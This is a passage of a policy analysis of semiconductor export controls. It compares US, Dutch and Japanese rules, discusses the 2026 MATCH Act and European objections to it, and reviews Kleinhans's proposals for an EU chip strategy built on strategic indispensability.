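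Suzuki advises Japan to pursue strategic indispensability, which means keeping its companies so necessary to others that the country is hard to coerce. Export controls can work against this aim, because each refused sale gives a Chinese fab a reason to find another supplier, as South Korean companies did after 2019. China can also retaliate by restricting materials that Japan needs. It tightened controls on gallium and germanium exports from 1 August 2023, shortly after the Japanese rule took effect. Suzuki reports a belief that Beijing saw Japan as a weaker link among the three countries.

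### How the three designs differ

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Names China | Any country outside the EU | All countries |
| Scope | Listed tools, plus any item under US rules that will help an advanced Chinese fab | Listed tools | 23 added items |
| Basis | National security and foreign policy | Public security, under an EU law that allows national controls | A ministerial ordinance, in a system built to stop weapons proliferation |
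| Chinese applications | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced fabs | Case by case | Left to practice; Suzuki expected refusals |

The Dutch and Japanese governments did not name China in their controls, so they could fit them into existing law and avoid openly joining an American campaign. The Dutch announcement of March 2023 mentioned neither China nor American pressure. But a neutral rule gives officials more discretion, so an outsider cannot tell from the text how strict it is. The Dutch government expected only about 20 applications a year, and Korteweg predicted that American officials would be ready with an opinion on each one.

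The allied rules also depend more on their lists. They lack the American provision for unlisted items, so the new controls don't cover a tool that falls just outside the technical description. This is one reason American officials kept asking for longer lists.

*Running on Ice* predicted that the allies would not accept Washington's security case against memory chips. The prediction held for the official Dutch reasoning. The Dutch explanatory note refers to advanced military equipment and the security of allies but does not single out memory. Suzuki does not mention a Japanese case against memory either. But the prediction was a weaker guide to the practical effects, because fabs use many of the same machines for logic and memory. Yeon points out that South Korea's SK Hynix could not bring EUV equipment to its DRAM plant in China in 2021, although the restriction was probably aimed at SMIC.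 The allies could therefore reject the argument about memory and still make advanced memory harder to produce in China.

### The MATCH Act

The arrangement relied on negotiation for its first three years, and BIS exempted both allies from its 2024 foreign direct product rule for tools. A bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would make cooperation much less voluntary. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill would cover more immersion lithography machines than the Dutch rule does.

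The Senate sponsors, Jim Risch, Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim, presented the bill as a way to level the playing field for American technology companies. Toolmakers made the same complaint in 2022, and ASML's sales partly support it. China accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's revenue when Korteweg wrote in 2023, and for nearly a third in 2025. But unequal treatment alone does not justify stricter controls, since Washington could also end it by relaxing its own. The case for the bill therefore depends on whether the additional machines would help China make advanced chips. SMIC's progress with repeated exposure suggests that at least some of them would.

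Servicing may matter more than new sales. A sales ban leaves a fab with the machines it already owns, but lithography machines need spare parts and regular adjustment to keep their overlay error low. According to Korteweg, ASML had moved some repair and maintenance work to China after the October 2022 restrictions on US persons, which allowed it to keep servicing machines it had sold there. The original bill would have barred ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already had, according to Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

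ASML expects China to provide around 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Demand for AI chips has pushed up ASML's sales elsewhere, so the lower share does not necessarily mean that Chinese orders have collapsed. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter, and a fifth of a full year at that pace would be about €9.4 billion, so the estimate is close to a worst case in which ASML loses nearly all its Chinese business.

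### Objections from Europe

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but Japan's experience with South Korea supports the claim, and Kleinhans made a similar argument about American tools in 2022. How much difference the MATCH Act would make is less clear, because Beijing was already funding domestic toolmakers and Chinese fabs have known for years that Washington might cut them off. A ban would mainly add guaranteed customers for Chinese lithography machines, which in 2022 were far behind ASML's.

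The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" before a summit with France on 2 December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a Chinese state media report. The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing mainly that the United States risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

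Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO, also quotes a warning from ASML's German supplier Zeiss that the bill could disrupt supply chains.

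Šefčovič added that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". Even if he is right, the sponsors mainly object to sales that European law allows. Many of the immersion machines in China arrived before the Dutch rule or under valid licences.

Šefčovič also offered to coordinate more closely with Washington, on an equal footing. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, reports that the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips, in June, while it was lobbying against the bill. The existing alignment is therefore holding, and the Dutch rule is stricter than it was in 2023, but the allies disagree about how much further to go and who should decide.

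Congress may soon settle the second point without them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed and needed only his approval. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, more cautiously describes his move as a signal of support. The bill was not yet law on 5 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the president signs it in late December and the 150 days start then, the allies will have until late May 2027.

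Negotiators have softened the clause on servicing. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the earlier version banned the work outright. The change could let ASML keep some revenue, but it does not meet the Dutch objection, because officials in Washington would still decide whether a Dutch company may service machines it made.

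## What should Europe do, according to Kleinhans and his co-authors?

Kleinhans addresses most of his advice to national governments. He wants them to stop aiming for a fixed share of world chip production, identify which of their companies the rest of the industry cannot easily replace, and hire officials who understand the sector. National governments also decide on export controls, so any European response to Washington or Beijing depends on them.

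### Who decides in the EU

The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items (products and technologies with both civilian and military uses) contains a common control list. A company generally needs a licence to export a listed item from the EU, and national authorities decide whether to grant it. The list largely follows the controls agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement and three similar international regimes.

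Governments can go further under Article 9, which allows national controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. *The power of control*, which Tobias Gehrke and Julian Ringhof wrote for the European Council on Foreign Relations in 2023, identifies the Dutch controls on chipmaking tools as the first use of this article. The Dutch government defined public security broadly. It wanted to prevent military use of Dutch goods, avoid unwanted strategic dependencies and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The last two aims were new to European export controls.

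Under Article 10, other member states may require a licence for the same items, but they don't have to. Gehrke and Ringhof point to the optics and lasers that the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make for ASML's machines. The Dutch rule did not automatically cover these parts, so a Chinese buyer could in principle have bought them legally while the Netherlands blocked the machines.

The Commission has limited means to close such gaps. Member states have authorised it to update the common list in line with international agreements. Ghiretti and Hmaidi, who wrote the EU essay in the 2023 CSIS collection, thought it could try to interpret this mandate more broadly, but governments can revoke the mandate by qualified majority. Either way, member states would still decide on licences.

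### Why Germany hardly noticed the controls

Ringhof and Kleinhans wrote the German essay in the same collection. They give three reasons why the October 2022 controls barely affected German companies:

- German chipmakers such as Infineon mainly sell power, car and industrial chips. They do not make the high-performance processors that BIS restricted.
- The controls did not extend to chemicals and wafers. Siltronic, a large wafer supplier, told investors that it expected no negative effects in China.
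- Most German toolmakers either made types of equipment that the rules left out or did their research and production outside the United States. Aixtron said the rules would not have affected it even if it had been an American company.

There was almost no public debate about the controls. The German parliament held no hearings on them, and industry associations stayed quiet, although both had reacted strongly to the Inflation Reduction Act, an American subsidy law for green technology.

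Some companies adjusted anyway. Merck, a German supplier of chipmaking chemicals, said it was trying to limit imports of important raw materials into China, especially from the United States, and to produce in China mainly for Chinese customers. Ringhof and Kleinhans call this an "in China, for China" strategy and think the controls may have accelerated it. The strategy shields a company from American rules, but it also puts more of a European supplier's production under Beijing's authority.

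Kleinhans and his co-authors expected three changes in German policy. German officials believed that the Dutch government had acted mainly under American pressure, and concluded that member states needed to coordinate more closely. The Commission made a similar case in a January 2024 White Paper and proposed a new regulation that would let it amend the common list. According to Bora and Rueda (2025), researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the French and German defence ministers replied that "the Commission has no role to play" in export controls. Germany has since given the Netherlands political support against the MATCH Act, but has been less willing to give up powers.

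The essay also predicted a broader view of security risk. Germany had become stricter about dual-use exports to China since 2018, but mainly to stop them from directly aiding the military or repression. Its national list covered only about 20 technologies beyond those on the common EU list. Germany's China strategy of July 2023 took account of China's policy of merging civilian and military research, and mentioned longer-term risks from exporting new key technologies. A year later, Germany introduced national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, which fits the prediction.

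The third change concerned the Wassenaar Arrangement. German officials thought it was too slow, even apart from the problem of Russia's membership, but they valued its legitimacy among countries outside the West. They therefore wanted to improve or supplement it, perhaps through the G7. In September 2025 the Commission added quantum technology and several kinds of chipmaking tools to the common EU list, including items on which the international regimes had not agreed. The EU thus got around the deadlock without using the G7, the route suggested in Germany's strategy.

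### The case against 20 percent

The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, is meant to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, had called for this share in July 2020, before there were signs of a global chip shortage. Two months later, an American industry report claimed that Europe had held 44 percent of world capacity in the 1990s. Kleinhans objects in interface's 2024 strategy paper that the report left out smaller fabs and that Europe's share had never exceeded 15 percent in the previous 40 years.

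It is unclear what the 20 percent refers to. The official target is a share of production by value, but politicians often treat it as a share of capacity, and in its 2024 progress report the Commission measured revenue across the whole supply chain. A new fab for cheap chips adds a lot of capacity but little value, so the choice of measure affects which projects look successful.

Kleinhans mainly objects that reaching the production target would not make Europe's chip supply much safer. An AI data centre needs processors, memory and power chips, and each type needs its own manufacturing process. A carmaker that lacks one chip cannot finish the car, however many others come from Europe. New fabs in Germany or France would still need foreign tools and chemicals, and would send most wafers to Asia for packaging. He thinks production targets make more sense for less diverse goods, such as steel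 or vaccines.

Kleinhans does not oppose subsidies for fabs, but he wants governments to say what the money is for. When he wrote, Germany had no published chip strategy, even though it was likely to spend more than €20 billion on a handful of projects.

Intel cancelled one of those projects, its planned fab in Magdeburg, in July 2025, mainly because too few customers had committed to it, according to *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel. European demand comes mostly from carmakers and industrial companies, which rarely need the newest chips, though one cancellation does not prove that an advanced fab in Europe could never be profitable. Public money has also fallen short of the €43 billion of public investment that the Chips Act was supposed to stimulate. By the end of 2025, approved state aid came to €13.75 billion.

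### What Kleinhans would do instead

Kleinhans recommends that Europe learn from Japan, which aims to be strategically indispensable. Governments would ask which foreign fabs and manufacturers depend on European suppliers, and how to maintain that dependence. His example is JSR, a leading Japanese maker of photoresists. A state-backed fund bought the company and took it off the stock market to strengthen Japan's position in chip materials.

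One measure of success would be the number of market-leading suppliers that the rest of the industry cannot do without. This number is closer to the aim than a production share, but harder to calculate. A large market share is a poor guide to how long customers would need to find a substitute.

He sets national governments four tasks:

1. Map the domestic chip industry in detail, including its suppliers of tools and chemicals.
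2. Decide why the state supports the industry and what it wants to achieve in the long term.
3. Employ enough officials who work only on chips.
4. Start small, by comparing notes with a few governments that have similar interests.

He compares the EU's staffing with that of the United States, where more than 140 people worked in the Commerce Department's chips office by August 2023. The law behind the office allowed the department to spend up to 2 percent of roughly $53 billion, or about $1 billion, on staff and other expenses. The Commission's digital department had only "two handfuls" of people working full time on chips, and most member states had few or none.

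The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the American office distributed subsidies itself, whereas national governments do most of that work in Europe. It also has little bearing on export controls, which BIS handles separately in the United States. Still, a government without specialists will struggle to judge an American claim about what a particular machine can do. In 2026 Bruegel repeated the complaint about staffing but cited Kleinhans for it, so the later paper does not show whether governments have hired more people since.

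Europe has done more on cooperation. By September 2025, all 27 EU countries had joined the Semicon Coalition, so it is no longer the small group Kleinhans had in mind.

### Export restrictions in a shortage

The Chips Act also provides for export restrictions to keep scarce goods in Europe. Kleinhans and Hess (2022) examined the draft in *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #3* and found that such restrictions would not secure supply. If the EU kept European tools at home to speed up construction of a fab, the fab would still need tools from the United States and Japan, which would "surely" retaliate. Foreign customers would also start to see European suppliers as unreliable, and the restrictions might help only a single European fab. For finished chips, Kleinhans and Hess recommend that manufacturers hold larger stocks instead.

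This warning limits what Europe can do with indispensable suppliers. Customers are willing to depend on a company partly because they expect it to deliver. Each time a government interrupts deliveries, they have more reason to pay for an alternative, as South Korean companies did after Japan's restrictions in 2019. Kleinhans and Hess were writing about shortages. To deter a hostile state, a government might accept the risk that customers turn elsewhere, but it could not often threaten to interrupt deliveries.

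### Common controls or restraint?

ECFR emphasises joint European action more than Kleinhans does. Gehrke and Ringhof considered a new regulation but thought governments would not agree to one soon. They proposed a non-binding framework in which member states would assess risks together and tell one another what effects they expected national controls to have. For exceptional cases, they wanted a new instrument that would let governments restrict exports of strategic civilian technology to a particular country by qualified majority. They also suggested an interim Wassenaar list for willing members, which would avoid Russia's veto while keeping the existing regime.

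*New US Export Controls* (2023), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), likewise called for updating European lists despite the deadlock in Wassenaar. It also proposed that if Europe adopted strong enough controls, the United States could stop applying its foreign direct product rule to trade between the two, as Washington had done for allies that joined the controls on Russia. BIS offered the Netherlands and Japan something similar in December 2024, when it exempted them from the new rule for tools. Such a bargain is weak because Congress can raise the standard after Europe has met it, as the MATCH Act shows.

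Bauer and Pandya make the case for restraint in *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, published by the free-trade think tank ECIPE. They argue that broad controls invite retaliation, reduce the revenue that pays for research and lead foreign companies to design American parts out of their products. They want the EU and the United States to align their measures through dialogue. Merck's efforts to avoid American materials support part of their argument. But their advice works only if Washington is willing to compromise, and they say little about what Europe should do when it is not.

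European companies themselves seem to prefer common rules. For Teer (2025), in *Semiconductors*, a paper from Institut Montaigne and the EU Institute for Security Studies, representatives of European chip companies and research organisations discussed four scenarios for January 2029. Nine of them then rated each scenario from 0 to 10:

| Scenario | Likelihood | In the EU's interest | Leverage over the US |
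|---|---|---|---|
| The US keeps expanding its own controls abroad | 7.89 | 2.78 | 2.11 |
| The EU decides on controls as a bloc | 3.22 | 6.44 | 4.89 |
| The US, Europe and Asian partners form a new regime | 3.44 | 5.55 | 3.67 |
| The US and China agree to relax controls | 4.89 | 3.00 | 2.56 |

The participants thought the two scenarios they liked least were the most likely. Late 2026 has elements of both, with looser American rules for H200 chips and a push for stricter ones on European tools. The participants said they would accept a wider range of restrictions in return for predictability if Europe also protected its market from underpriced Chinese chips. These nine people cannot speak for the whole industry and have an obvious interest in that protection. It is still notable that they gave even a united EU less than 5 out of 10 for leverage over Washington.

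Bruegel suggests a compromise modelled on the EU's screening of foreign investment. National governments would keep the final decision, because they have the intelligence services and are closer to the companies. They would have to share information and consult one another, and the Commission would give an opinion on cases that affect several countries. This seems the most realistic of the proposals for common action, since it does not ask France and Germany to hand over licensing. Washington could still press one government, but that government would have to consult the others before it answered.

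### Does indispensability give Europe leverage?

In theory, if Europe is home to indispensable suppliers, foreign governments need its consent for some of their own measures, it can threaten to retaliate, and its customers have an interest in keeping it stable and supplied.

ASML is the best test, and the result is mixed. Its monopoly let the Dutch government shape its own controls, but it also attracted American pressure that the government could not resist. Bora and Rueda explain that when BIS claimed authority over two older ASML models in 2023, it lowered the minimum share of American content from 25 percent to zero. Threatening to withhold machines from American chipmakers would hurt ASML and strain the alliance Europe relies on for its defence.

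Europe has already used up part of its leverage against China. ASML cannot sell EUV machines there, so Europe cannot threaten to withhold them. It could still withhold older machines, spare parts and servicing, but the MATCH Act would give Washington control over much of that as well.

China also has leverage. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government froze the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of mature-node chips based in the Netherlands, after the company began moving production know-how to China. A Dutch court removed its Chinese-appointed chief executive. Beijing then blocked exports of chips that Nexperia fabricated in Hamburg and packaged in Dongguan. European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention. The case confirms Kleinhans's point that a fab in Europe does not secure supply if the packaging happens elsewhere. Having ASML did not protect the Netherlands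 from retaliation.

Raw materials are another weak point. China produces about 90 percent of the world's gallium, which some chips require. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), from the industry association for chip suppliers, reports that Chinese gallium exports fell to 3 kilograms worldwide in April 2026. Almost all of May's exports went to Japan. Kleinhans holds Japan up as a model, but it too had received no Chinese gallium since the previous year.

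Being indispensable gives other governments a reason to negotiate with Europe, but it offers weak protection when one small country has to use it alone. The national maps and specialists Kleinhans proposes would help European governments see what they can bargain with. These governments would need something like the joint procedures proposed by ECFR or Bruegel to bargain together.

### EU policy in 2026

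On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Chips Act as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The proposal only partly follows Kleinhans's advice. It would extend state aid for first-of-a-kind projects from manufacturing to the whole supply chain, which could help makers of tools and chemicals. It would also create a mechanism for governments to consult industry. But the Commission still wants more advanced production in Europe, and it proposed additional crisis measures even though Kleinhans and Hess had found the original ones ineffective.

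The package puts more emphasis on demand than the first Chips Act did. A separate proposal on cloud computing and AI is meant to create customers for European chips by expanding data centres and favouring European cloud services in public purchasing. This responds to the lack of customers that ended Intel's project in Magdeburg. Shortly before the package came out, Bruegel advised caution about such preferences because they distort markets and governments buy relatively few chips.

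Europe has meanwhile moved closer to Washington. The EU, Germany and Greece have joined the Netherlands in Pax Silica, which SEMI Europe sees as a sign that European and American supply chain policies are gradually converging. Membership gives Europeans another place to raise objections, but it has not settled the dispute over the MATCH Act.
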